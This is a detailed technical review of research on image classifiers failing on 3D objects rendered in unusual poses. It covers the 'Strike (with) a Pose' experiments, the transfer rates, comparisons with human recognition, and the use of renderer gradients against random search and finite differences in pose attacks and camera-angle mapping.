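Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept 30, each matching an ImageNet label. Twenty are vehicles, and the other ten are things a driver might pass in the street, such as a traffic light, a parking meter, an umbrella, a German shepherd and a pair of jeans. They kept a model only if it looked real to a person and Inception-v3 labeled it correctly with high confidence.

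They then checked that the classifier recognized the objects in ordinary views. For each object, they rendered 36 upright views at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, turning the object 30 degrees at a time. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these correctly, with an average confidence of 0.78. This accuracy is higher than on real photographs, probably in part because they had used the classifier to help select the objects. According to a caption in the supplement, these views came from the Neural Mesh Renderer, and they had a white background, so the images differed somewhat from those in the main experiment.

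As a second check, Alcorn and colleagues compared renders with photographs. They found photographs online, erased the object in Photoshop and put a 3D model in its place, in the same pose. They made 116 such pairs and judged that most of the renders would pass for photographs if shown alone. Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the render the same top label in 71.43% of a set of 56 pairs, which used 17 extra 3D models.

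In the main experiment, every object appeared on a flat grey background, the average colour of ImageNet's pixels. Classifiers can sometimes guess a label from the background alone, so a road behind a bus would have made the results harder to interpret.

### Three million poses per object

For each image, the program drew the roll, pitch and yaw independently and uniformly from the full circle. It drew the depth uniformly from a range of 28 units. The sideways and vertical positions each came from $[-s, s]$, where

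$$s = d \tan(8.213^\circ)$$

and $d$ is the distance from the camera. This keeps the object's centre inside the frame, though the frame can still cut off part of the object. Alcorn and colleagues drew a million poses per object under each of three lightings (bright, medium and dark), which makes 90 million images in all.

Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in 3.09% of its images. Accuracy was lowest for the jeep, at 0.29%, and highest for the umbrella, at 49.88%. It was 3.48% for the school bus, 4.31% for the fire engine and 26.32% for the street sign. For the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst lighting. Alcorn and colleagues conclude that lighting would not change the overall finding, which is fair, although 2.29 points is large relative to 3.09%.

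The wrong answers varied widely. Across the 30 objects, the classifier used 990 of its 1,000 labels, and 797 of them appeared as wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7. At that level of confidence, the median object received 240 different wrong labels. But the typical confidence was only 0.21 for a wrong answer, compared with 0.41 for a correct one, so a system that ignored weak predictions would discard many of these mistakes.

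For the median object, a random pose fools the classifier about 97% of the time, so an untargeted attacker hardly needs to search and a renderer's gradient could add little. A gradient might be worth computing for a targeted attack, and the paper compares search methods only for targeted attacks.

### Small changes to a pose

To measure sensitivity, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified random poses of each object. They resampled one of the six pose parameters 100 times, keeping the other five fixed, and recorded how often the classifier mislabeled the object and the smallest change that caused an error. The table gives medians across objects.

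| What changed | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

These small angles were measured from random poses that the classifier happened to get right, many of which were probably already tilted or partly out of frame. The result means that the correctly classified poses form small regions, and that a randomly chosen pose in one of them tends to be close to its edge. It doesn't mean that tipping an upright bus by eight degrees usually fools the network.

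Alcorn and colleagues also mapped the islands directly. They centred each of 15 vehicles close to the camera, fixed its yaw at 45 degrees and varied only the pitch and roll. They report that 83% of the sampled poses, apparently those in this map, fooled the classifier for all 15 vehicles.

### Transfer to other networks

Alcorn and colleagues next took 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on the images. AlexNet (2012) misclassified a median of 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 (2016) misclassified 99.4%.

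AlexNet's 99.9% is weak evidence of transfer because it is hardly higher than the network's ordinary error rate on random poses. In a separate experiment in the same paper, AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong, without any selection for poses that had fooled Inception-v3. The wrong labels are better evidence that the networks share weaknesses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its errors. Both rates are far higher than random guessing among 1,000 labels would produce.

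YOLOv3 is an object detector, which draws boxes around objects as well as naming them, and it was trained on a different set of photographs with only 80 labels. The test used the 13 of the 30 objects that had a matching label and were easy for YOLOv3 in ordinary views. It has a proper baseline, which is YOLOv3's accuracy of 81.03% on random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. On poses that had fooled Inception-v3, YOLOv3 was right 24.5% of the time, which gives the 75.5% transfer rate in the paper's abstract. Part of the gap between the two accuracies is probably due to how large the objects appear, because the poses that Inception-v3 gets right tend to be close to the camera.

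YOLOv3's accuracy also varied widely between objects. It recognised the school bus in 0.3% of the adversarial poses, the umbrella in 67%, and the jeans, for which the correct answer was "person", in 70%.

### Photographs and videos

Some misclassifications might occur only with renders and not with photographs. To test this, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each kind of object, and posed their 3D models to match. The classifier also got 98.3% of the renders wrong when the photograph showed an unusual view. It got about 45% right when the photograph looked like a typical ImageNet picture, so in those cases the 3D models were easier to recognise than the real objects.

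The researchers also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles, and found frames that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence. In both tests, they either started from known failures or searched for them. The results are therefore good evidence that adversarial poses exist outside the renderer, but they don't show how often a real camera would capture one.

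The simplest explanation for the failures is that the training images rarely show objects in these poses, since people rarely photograph a bus, for example, from underneath. Alcorn and colleagues took a selection of adversarial poses and looked for the most similar pictures among the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training images of the same kind of object, but found none that looked alike.

### Training on the failures

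One possible remedy is to add unusual poses to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects, a form of adversarial training, and tested it on a million new random poses per object. The median error fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for the 30 objects used in training, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven held-out 3D models of the same kinds of object. On these held-out models, errors made with confidence above 0.7 fell from 48.2% to 33.3%.

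The experiment's design makes even the 6.7% hard to interpret, so we can't safely conclude that the network memorised the 30 objects and learned little about pose. Each object's renders were put in a new category instead of an existing ImageNet one, and either label counted as correct in the test. All the renders also had the same grey background. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the network might have used the grey to separate the 30 new categories from the 1,000 old ones, and then told the objects apart by features unrelated to their shape.

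The 89.2% means less than it first appears to, because the network had 3D training data for only one school bus or one jeep. It might have learned more from many different buses. Alcorn and colleagues thought so too, but they couldn't test the idea because no public collection of 3D models was large and realistic enough.

### What the 97% measures

Adobe Research's *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* reported that the network misclassified objects "in 97 percent of their poses overall". The abstract of *Strike (with) a Pose* similarly refers to 97% of the objects' "pose space".

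The error rate is one minus the median accuracy across 30 objects. The mean accuracy is 7.1%, which gives a mean error rate of about 93%. Mean accuracy is more than twice the median because accuracy was far higher on a few objects, such as the umbrella.

The percentage of poses that a network classifies correctly depends on which poses the experimenters allow and how often they sample each one. In the matching set-up for the Neural Mesh Renderer, objects stood between 2 and 30 units from the camera, and the OpenGL experiment used a range of the same width. With uniform sampling over those distances, 79% of the images show the object more than 8 units away, farther than any view in the realism check. At 30 units, an object appears only 13% as wide as it does at 4 units. Alcorn and colleagues report that correct classifications were heavily concentrated near the camera, so halving the maximum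 distance would very likely have raised the accuracy without any change to the network.

Random rotation also makes ordinary views rare. Only one random draw in 18 leaves an object within 30 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll, and only about 1.2% of the images also have the object at a distance of at most 8 units. A classifier that recognised all of these fairly ordinary views and nothing else would score 1.2%, so a score of 3.09% is compatible with good performance on normal photographs.

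Drawing the three angles uniformly does not make all orientations equally likely. The object's roll axis, which on a vehicle normally runs from front to back, is within 30 degrees of vertical in a third of the images, compared with 13% if orientations were uniform. The sample therefore overrepresents vehicles standing on their noses or tails.

Distance alone does not explain these failures. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same sampling procedure on five balls, which look much alike from every side. Inception-v3 misclassified only 4% to 5% of the images of three soccer balls. Its error rates for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball were 47% and 48%, but many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. A soccer ball may be unusually easy to recognise when small, but the results show that the network could handle most of the distance range for at least one kind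 of object. The map of 15 nearby vehicles also shows it failing at a distance where small size cannot explain the errors.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested rotation separately from changes in position and size. They adapted the code from *Strike (with) a Pose* to rotate 17 objects about one axis at a time, keeping each object centred and at a fixed size. Across 38 networks, accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower in unusual poses than in upright ones, and the largest drop was 45.5 points. ResNet-50 scored 93% on the upright views, so even the largest drop would have left it recognising nearly half of the rotated ones.

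Turning the objects about all three axes cost the networks another 6 to 16.5 points. When Abbas and Deny also shrank the objects, in some images almost to the limit of what they themselves could recognise, the total loss ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the combined accuracy well:

$$P(\text{correct when rotated and shrunk}) \approx P(\text{correct when rotated}) \times P(\text{correct when shrunk})$$

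This explains much of why *Strike (with) a Pose* found such low accuracy. It varied rotation, size and position together, and if each causes additional errors, few correct answers remain. The comparison is inexact because Abbas and Deny chose objects that ResNet-50 recognised easily when upright.

Some of the errors may also be unavoidable. Abbas and Deny point out that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. ImageNet has separate labels for jeeps, pickups, minivans, minibuses and beach wagons, and all five scored below 1% in the random poses. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call classifying an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task", meaning that the image may not contain enough information to determine the right label. Ambiguity can't explain every error, though, since even the best network in the later study classified a cannon at 90 degrees as a harp.

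The 97% figure describes how networks in use in 2019 handled one deliberately broad set of images. It does not estimate how often such a network would fail on the road, and it does not apply to current models, several of which handle unusual views far better.

### How well people do

A classifier's mistake on an image counts against it only if people can recognise the object. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested this with 24 people and renders of 51 kinds of object. After each image, the viewer chose between two names, the correct one and a wrong one usually taken from the guesses of EfficientNet, a strong image classifier.

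| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

People given time to look, about two seconds per image, lost no accuracy when the object was rotated. When they saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that cuts off further processing, they did about as well as the networks. Ollikka and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people took longer to name a drawing of an object the further it was turned from upright. Recognising a strange pose seems to require extra processing that a network with a fixed number of steps doesn't do.

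The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, since EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. On the other rotated images, the five networks averaged 80%, while people with unlimited time were almost always right. The format also helped people, because they chose between two names instead of 1,000, and seeing names such as "stretcher" or "matchstick" could help them reconsider a puzzling picture. People choosing from ImageNet's full list would surely score below 98.9%, particularly on images like a jeep seen from below.

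People and networks with similar scores can still make different mistakes. The poses that fooled EfficientNet also tended to fool the other networks, whose average score on them fell to 54.2%, but people found them no harder than the other poses, even at 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. People and networks agree more about which kinds of change make recognition difficult in general. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation Make Object Recognition Harder* (2016) compared two networks with 89 people who saw images only briefly, and found that people and networks ranked changes in position, size and rotation similarly by difficulty.

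People's success with unusual views also depends on whether the image includes shading. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, gave students ten categories to choose from and covered each object in a misleading texture, such as butterfly wings on an elephant. With shading, the students named 95% of the objects correctly from usual viewpoints and 94% from unusual ones, mostly from behind. Without shading, they still named 95% correctly from usual viewpoints, but only 85% from unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues take this as evidence that people use shading to work out an object's 3D shape when its outline is uninformative. The networks they tested gained more from shading in usual views than in unusual ones, as if shading were just another surface pattern.

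Many of the images in *Strike (with) a Pose* would have been harder for people to recognize than those in these experiments. An object 30 units from the camera covers too few pixels to show much shading or detail, and the experiments with unlimited viewing time did not shrink the objects.

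## Neural Mesh Renderer gradients against finite differences and random search

Random poses easily produce wrong labels, but getting a particular wrong label is harder. Alcorn and colleagues compared random search, gradient descent with finite differences, and gradient descent with the Neural Mesh Renderer's gradients on this second task. The method using the renderer's gradients performed far worse than the other two.

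### The targeted experiment

For each of the 30 objects, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that came up most often in the earlier random sampling. Each method made 50 attempts at each target, or 75,000 in all.

For every attempt, the program first drew ten random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths and started from the one of these 300 that gave the target label the highest probability. Alcorn and colleagues spread the draws over depth because their preliminary runs suggested that an object's size in the image strongly affects the classifier's output. Each method then had 100 iterations.

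In each iteration, random search drew a new pose with a depth between the two best-performing depths from the starting round. The finite-difference method estimated the gradient of the loss for each parameter from two renders in which that parameter differed by 0.001, then moved the parameter by 0.001 times the gradient. The third method used gradients from the Neural Mesh Renderer's backward pass.

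For each attempt, Alcorn and colleagues recorded whether the search hit the target label and the highest probability the classifier gave that label. The table gives medians over all object-target pairs. The render counts exclude the 300 renders used to find a starting pose.

| Method | Hit rate | Target probability | Renders per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 | 100 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 | 1,800 |
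| Neural Mesh Renderer gradients | 32% | 0.22 | 100, each with a backward pass |

The first two methods used the ordinary renderer, ModernGL. Alcorn and colleagues warn that the last row is not directly comparable with the others, because the two renderers did not match exactly.

The choice of targets favours random search, because the targets were the wrong labels that random poses produced most often. The experiment didn't test labels that turn up once in a million random poses. Another 100 random draws would almost never find such a label, and a gradient might help much more.

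### Counting the renders

With nine parameters and 18 renders a step, finite differences had 18 times as many looks at the object as random search did.

A rough calculation suggests how much that matters. If each random draw has the same chance $p$ of hitting the target, a hit rate of 78% in 100 draws implies

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.78)^{1/100} \approx 0.015$$

At that rate, random search would reach 92% after about 167 draws, far fewer than 1,800. If the 300 starting renders also count as chances to hit the target, the total for random search rises to about 670, against 2,100 for finite differences. The true number is probably higher, because the chance of a hit surely varies between attempts, some of which start with a poor range of depths. Even so, random search may well have needed fewer renders to get a hit. Finite differences may be more useful for raising the target's probability once the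 search is close, where Loper and Black had found random sampling weak.

ModernGL is so much faster than the Neural Mesh Renderer that the 18 ordinary renders in a finite-difference step probably took less time than one differentiable render. Most of the step's time then likely went to the 18 runs of Inception-v3.

The step could also have used only 12 renders, a third fewer. The image already repeats every 360 degrees, so gradient descent on the six pose parameters, without the cosines and sines, would not have encountered a discontinuity.

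### Attempts to repair the renderer's gradients

Alcorn and colleagues obtained the 32% after preparing the meshes to improve the result. Kato and colleagues gave every triangle its own small block of colours, so a large panel gets no more colour detail than a tiny one, and a bus with a few big panels looks blurred. Alcorn and colleagues therefore tessellated the meshes in 3ds Max, dividing the triangles into smaller ones. The average mesh grew from 9,908 triangles to 147,849. The minivan went from 1,548 to 271,178, while four objects, including the umbrella and the jeans, were unchanged. The finer meshes looked sharper and close to ModernGL's renders, but their gradients required more computation. With the original algorithm, a 256 × 256 image of an average object now involved about 9.7 billion pixel-triangle pairs, up from 650 million.

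In preliminary runs the gradients seemed noisy. The renderer is deterministic and returns the same gradient every time for the same pose, so "noisy" here presumably means that the gradient changed erratically from one pose to the next. As a remedy, Alcorn and colleagues replaced the single rotation with a chain of 50, followed by one translation:

$$M = T\,R_{49}R_{48}\cdots R_0$$

The program backpropagated gradients to all 50 rotations at once. Longer chains of rotations raised the hit rate and the target's probability and needed fewer steps, so all the reported results use chains of 50.

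It's doubtful that the chain worked by reducing noise, because all 50 slopes come from the same backward pass. Suppose that every rotation turns the object about the same axis. The total turn is the sum of the 50 angles, so the loss has the same slope $g$ with respect to each of them. With a learning rate of $\gamma$, one step changes the total turn by

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{i=0}^{49} (-\gamma g) = -50\,\gamma g$$

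This has the same effect as making the learning rate 50 times larger. Rotations about different axes complicate the algebra, but the effect is much the same for small turns. If this reading is right, the original steps were too short, and a better-tuned step size might have improved the result further.

The other attempted repair used six cameras around the object. A triangle hidden from one camera gets no gradient from that view, but it may be visible from another. At each step, the program computed gradients for all six views and moved the object according to the view with the lowest loss. Six cameras did worse than one. For the bald eagle, the success rate fell from 44% to 23%, and the average number of steps rose from 71.8 to 81.3. For the tiger cat, the success rate fell from 15% to 4%, and the average number of steps rose from 90.7 to 96.8. Each figure is an average over 2,500 attempts,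 but Alcorn and colleagues tested only these two objects because of the computation involved. They suggest that several views might do better than one if the search had more steps.

The decline is odd, because six cameras let the search try six poses at every step. If the gradient were accurate and the steps small, each step would lower the loss in the best view, so the lowest loss over the six views could only fall. It seems more likely that the success rate halved because the steps often failed to lower the loss than because the search settled in worse local minima, which can happen even with accurate gradients.

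### How much the renderer mismatch explains

Alcorn and colleagues list two known differences between the set-ups. They had to match the lighting by eye because the same settings looked different in the two renderers, although the paper reports identical light strengths for both. Their manual tessellation also did not exactly reproduce ModernGL's output.

The 50 target labels for each object came from random sampling with ModernGL, which may also have put searches with the Neural Mesh Renderer at a disadvantage. A label that is common in ModernGL's images of a fire truck might be rarer in the Neural Mesh Renderer's, and therefore harder for any search with that renderer to reach.

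Alcorn and colleagues say in a footnote that they also compared the two kinds of gradient inside the Neural Mesh Renderer alone, which avoids the mismatch, and that finite differences were again more stable and more effective. If so, the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. But they give no figures, so the footnote doesn't show how much of the gap between 92% and 32% remained. They also report no random search inside the Neural Mesh Renderer, so the finding that its gradients did worse than random search comes from a comparison across two renderers.

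### A rugged landscape

Alcorn and colleagues call the loss "highly non-convex", meaning here that it has many local minima. Their maps of pitch and roll support this, as does other researchers' work on simpler problems.

Laine and colleagues returned to the cube-fitting task, where Soft Rasterizer's best average error was 63.57 degrees. They got 48.62 degrees by using an ordinary sharp image and adding random noise to the pose during the search, but they still call gradient descent from a random start ineffective for this problem. When they searched without gradients first and used gradients only from the best pose found, the error fell to 22.49 degrees. In most of the remaining failures, the cube's outline was right but its colours were on the wrong faces. Random turns that swap the faces while keeping the outline reduced the average error to 2.61 degrees.

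The cube also shows how strong random search is with so few parameters. Liu and colleagues used a single random guess as the baseline, which makes the gradients look better than a search over many guesses would. Among 100 random orientations, the closest is on average about 29 degrees from the target, compared with 93.40 degrees for the Neural Mesh Renderer's gradients without scheduling. A real search would have to pick the closest orientation by its loss and would sometimes choose wrongly, but its average error could be well above 29 degrees and still be lower than that of the gradients.

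Even correct gradients can fail to guide a search over poses. *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing* (2022) gives the example of a cup whose handle is out of sight. No tiny rotation brings the handle back into view, so the match with the target image does not improve and the gradient is zero. A classifier's loss would rarely be perfectly flat, because rotation still changes the visible shading and surface patterns, but its gradient may not point towards a pose that reveals the hidden part.

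A search can also lower the loss while moving further from the true pose. In *Approximate Differentiable Rendering with Algebraic Surfaces* (2022), pose fitting with PyTorch3D cut the image error substantially, but the rotation error grew from 12 to 16 degrees and the position error from 8% to 15%. This would not matter in an attack, where any pose with a low loss will do. In the targeted experiment, by contrast, the Neural Mesh Renderer often did not reach a low loss.

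There is good evidence that the rugged landscape is an obstacle, which helps explain why random search did so well. But it can't explain why one gradient method scored 92% and the other 32%, because both descended from starting poses chosen by the same procedure, on landscapes that should have been similar apart from the renderer mismatch.

### Bias in the approximate gradient

The Neural Mesh Renderer's backward pass uses a hand-made slope at edges, so its gradient can point the wrong way. One source of error is the sign test, which passes on a slope only if changing the pixel would reduce the loss. Take two pixels just outside an edge, at equal distances from it. Covering either one would brighten it by 0.6. The classifier's loss has a slope of $-0.5$ at one pixel and $+0.5$ at the other, so covering both changes the loss by

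$$(-0.5)(0.6) + (0.5)(0.6) = 0$$

The move yields no net improvement, but the renderer's gradient still points toward it because the gradient includes the pixel that would improve and omits the one that would get worse.

This rarely matters in silhouette matching, which the renderer was built for, because neighbouring pixels along an edge usually need the same change. But a classifier's gradient often changes sign from one pixel to the next. This may explain why the renderer's gradient could shape a chair from silhouettes but did badly with Inception-v3. Switching the rule off would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

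Some outside evidence suggests that the Neural Mesh Renderer's gradient is unreliable for pose searches. *Analytical Derivatives for Differentiable Renderer* (2019) fitted a human body model to silhouettes and found that the renderer often got stuck in local minima. The paper attributes this to sharp edges in the image and a backward pass that does not match the forward one. This evidence is fairly weak because it consists of example pictures in a paper that proposes a rival renderer. In the cube experiments by Liu and colleagues, Soft Rasterizer ended closer to the target. Its backward pass matches its forward one, but it also blurs the image, so the better gradient may not be why it did better.

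The general theory comes from robotics. Physics simulators can also supply gradients, and contact between objects creates jumps much like those at a triangle's edge. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, smoothed such problems by adding random noise $\epsilon$ to the parameter $\theta$ and compared two estimates of the slope of the average result. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $N$ samples, these are

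$$\hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f'(\theta+\epsilon_i), \qquad \hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\theta+\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

The estimate $\hat g_1$ averages the simulator's own derivatives. The estimate $\hat g_0$ uses only the function's values, so it works with any simulator.

Both estimates can be compared on a white triangle that has to slide two units to cover a black pixel, with noise of standard deviation 1. About 2.3% of the samples cover the pixel, and this share rises at a rate of 0.054 per unit as the triangle moves closer. The exact derivative is zero in every sample, so $\hat g_1$ is zero however many samples it uses. The samples also have zero variance, which makes the wrong answer look reliable. The estimate $\hat g_0$ averages 0.054, the correct value, because the samples that reach the pixel are those with a large positive $\epsilon$.

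Softening the jump does not necessarily fix this. Suh and colleagues consider a derivative that is zero except with a small probability $\beta$, when it is $1/\beta$. Its true average is 1, but with $\beta = 0.001$, a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros. They call this "empirical bias", and it should also affect a soft rasterizer with a very narrow blur.

The theory doesn't apply directly to the Neural Mesh Renderer, which avoids the zero gradient by using linear interpolation. For the same pixel, the renderer gives a slope of 0.5 for moving the whole edge. Gaussian smoothing gives a slope of at most 0.12 at that distance, whatever the noise level, so the renderer's slope is not that of a Gaussian-smoothed image.

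Two rendering papers applied sampling to pose. *Differentiable Rendering with Perturbed Optimizers* (2021) adds random noise to the rasterization step. It fit poses better than Soft Rasterizer, though local minima still affected the average error. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) treats an ordinary renderer as a black box and recovers a camera's pose, described by four numbers, from an image of a teapot, starting from an angle that is off by 15 to 75 degrees. Smoothing the rendered image worked better in that experiment than smoothing the loss. Smoothing the loss may work better for a classifier, because averaging many renders produces faint, overlapping copies of the object, unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

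Theory and experiment both support the claim that gradients at edges can mislead a search, and that sampling is a workable substitute when there are few parameters. It remains unproven that this bias caused the 32%.

### Erratic slopes near an edge

Alcorn and colleagues complained of noise, and the straight-line rule gives a reason to expect it. The slope is the colour change divided by the edge's distance from the pixel's centre, so it grows without limit as that distance shrinks. With a colour change of 0.6, the slope is 0.6 at a distance of one pixel and 60 at a hundredth of a pixel.

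If 100 pixels lie within one pixel's width of the outline, at evenly spaced distances from it, the closest one supplies about a fifth of the summed magnitude of their slopes. When the object turns slightly and the edge crosses that pixel, its contribution changes abruptly and another pixel becomes the largest contributor. The direction of the whole gradient could therefore swing from step to step, depending on which few pixels lie nearest to an edge. Nobody appears to have measured this in a pose attack.

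Recent work in robotics suggests taking noise at least as seriously as bias. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed that jumps can corrupt a simulator's gradients. Then they turned to standard robot-control tasks and simply mixed the two estimates according to their variances:

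$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_0)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_0) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_1)}$$

If the sampled estimate has four times the variance of the simulator's gradient, the simulator's gradient gets 80% of the weight. With this weighting at each time step, the method did well without any test for jumps, and Onoda and colleagues conclude that empirical bias matters very little in those tasks. A pose attack could weight renderer and sampled gradients the same way, but the result may not carry over, because a robot's simulator usually gives exact derivatives between contacts, while the Neural Mesh Renderer's gradients are approximate at every edge.

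### Patterns that slide inside a triangle

The straight-line rule does not account for how a surface's texture shifts under the pixels when a triangle moves. Finite differences include this effect because they compare two complete renders.

At a distance of 16 units, the camera's view is about 4.6 units wide. Moving the object 0.001 units between two renders therefore shifts it by about 0.06 pixels in an image 299 pixels wide, Inception-v3's usual input size. If the object has 200 pixels of upright outline, only about 13 of them change between object and background, which gives a rough sample of the change along the outline. The comparison also captures slight changes in shading and pattern across thousands of interior pixels, so much of the useful information in the finite-difference gradient may have come from inside the object.

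This explanation would be convincing if the Neural Mesh Renderer had drawn the original meshes, but tessellation weakens it. The school bus had 229,584 triangles after tessellation. If half of them face the camera and the bus covers a square 150 pixels wide, there are about five triangles per pixel. At that density, the gradients at the boundaries between triangles should restore part of the missing signal, though it is unknown how accurate that part is when triangles are smaller than a pixel. Repeating the experiment with a renderer that differentiates the pattern exactly, such as DIB-R, would show how much the missing signal mattered.

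### How later work describes the study

Several later publications overstate the Neural Mesh Renderer's role in these results. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write that Alcorn and colleagues used the renderer for "a fully differentiable pipeline" that attacks classifiers with gradients. That pipeline was the least successful of the three methods in the targeted experiment.

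Hull and colleagues introduce pose attacks by saying that differentiable rendering lets attackers generate precise poses. Their first example is the finding that Inception-v3 misclassifies 97% of the pose space, which they cite alongside the transfer rates to other networks. These figures come from random poses rendered with ModernGL, without any use of gradients.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, only the Neural Mesh Renderer method needed access to the classifier's structure and weights. Random search and finite differences need just its output probabilities. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues nevertheless class the study as a white-box attack and say that the attacker has this access, as in the one-step pixel attack by Goodfellow and colleagues. A few pages later, they describe an attack that estimates pixel gradients by central differences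 and correctly call it black-box. By the same standard, the most successful pose attack in *Strike (with) a Pose* was also black-box.

An attacker can search for adversarial poses with a free graphics library and a model that reports its probabilities, so keeping the model's weights secret offers little protection. Readers can understandably miss this because Alcorn and colleagues present their work as a framework for optimising a scene, and their diagram shows a gradient flowing back through a differentiable renderer as one of two options.

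## Using renderer gradients to map the camera angles a classifier can handle

A targeted search ends with a single pose and doesn't show how far the failure extends around it. Hamdi and Ghanem instead looked for ranges of camera angles in which a classifier succeeds or fails. They rendered their images with the Neural Mesh Renderer, and one of their three methods also used the renderer's gradient. In the targeted attacks, searching with that gradient had done worse than random search.

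### Maps of the score

In this study each object stays upright in the centre of the image, and only the camera moves. Its azimuth is the angle around the object, from 0 to 360 degrees. Its elevation runs from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead. For an object $S_z$ of class $z$, the score at camera angles $u$ is the probability that the classifier $C$ gives to the correct label:

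$$f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u))$$

Hamdi and Ghanem mapped this score without needing gradients, by computing it on a grid, apparently in steps of three degrees. This takes about 4,000 images for each object and network, or 1.6 million runs for their 100 objects and four networks.

These views are far more ordinary than the random poses in *Strike (with) a Pose*, but the classifiers still fail on some of them. A small change of azimuth took Inception-v3's score for a teapot from 100% to almost zero, although people in the lab recognised the teapot from every angle. Some of these failures lie inside regions where the network is otherwise very confident. Hamdi and Ghanem call these "traps", because a tester who checked a few views on either side would not suspect them. They saw traps mostly in Inception-v3 and mostly with complicated shapes such as a chair, though they judged this by looking at the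 maps, without counting.

Some holes remained after the researchers averaged the maps of ten objects of one kind, such as cups, over the different networks. The researchers suggest that ImageNet contains few photographs from those angles, which is plausible, but they did not count the training images by angle. Some views may also be ambiguous, such as a cup with its handle out of sight.

### Growing a region from one camera angle

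A grid with $N$ points per parameter needs $N^n$ images for $n$ parameters. With 180 points per parameter, two parameters need 32,400 images and eight need about $10^{18}$. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore start from one camera angle and grow a region around it.

With azimuth alone, the region is an interval from $a$ to $b$. The simplest of the three methods, which they call naive, minimises

$$L = -\int_a^b f(u)\,du + \frac{\lambda}{2}(b-a)^2$$

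The first term rewards an interval for enclosing high scores. Since scores are never negative, that term alone would make the interval grow forever, so the second term penalises width. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a step of gradient descent moves the right bound by

$$\Delta b = \eta\,[\,f(b) - \lambda(b-a)\,]$$

The derivative of an integral with respect to its upper endpoint is the function's value there, so the method can use gradient descent without differentiating the classifier or the renderer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value in the experiments, and an interval 4 units wide, a score of 0.9 at $b$ makes the bracket $+0.5$ and the bound moves outward. A score of 0.2 makes the bracket $-0.2$ and the bound moves inward.

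No score exceeds 1, so the interval can't settle at a width above $1/\lambda$, or 10 units. If the units are degrees, this would explain why the naive method tends to find small regions.

The other two methods replace the penalty with a thin border just outside the interval. They look for an interval with high scores inside and low scores in the border, which reaches from $b$ to $B = b + \alpha(b-a)/2$ on the right and from $a$ to $A = a - \alpha(b-a)/2$ on the left. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an interval of 100 degrees has a border of 2.5 degrees on each side. The black-box version uses only scores:

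$$\Delta b = \eta\left[\,2f(b) - \left(1+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)f(B) - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}f(A)\right]$$

The white-box version lets the border shrink to nothing, which brings in the derivative of the score at the bound:

$$\Delta b = \eta\left[\left(1-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\right)f(b) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big((b-a)\,f'(b) + f(a)\big)\right]$$

Backpropagation through the classifier and the Neural Mesh Renderer gives $f'(b)$. This derivative moves the bound outward if the score is falling beyond $b$ and back inward if the score is rising again, so the bound tends to settle at the bottom of a dip in the score.

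### How much the gradient contributed

Hamdi and Ghanem set $\beta$, which controls the weight of the derivative, to 0.0009. Their upper limit on $\beta$ for two parameters is about 0.67.

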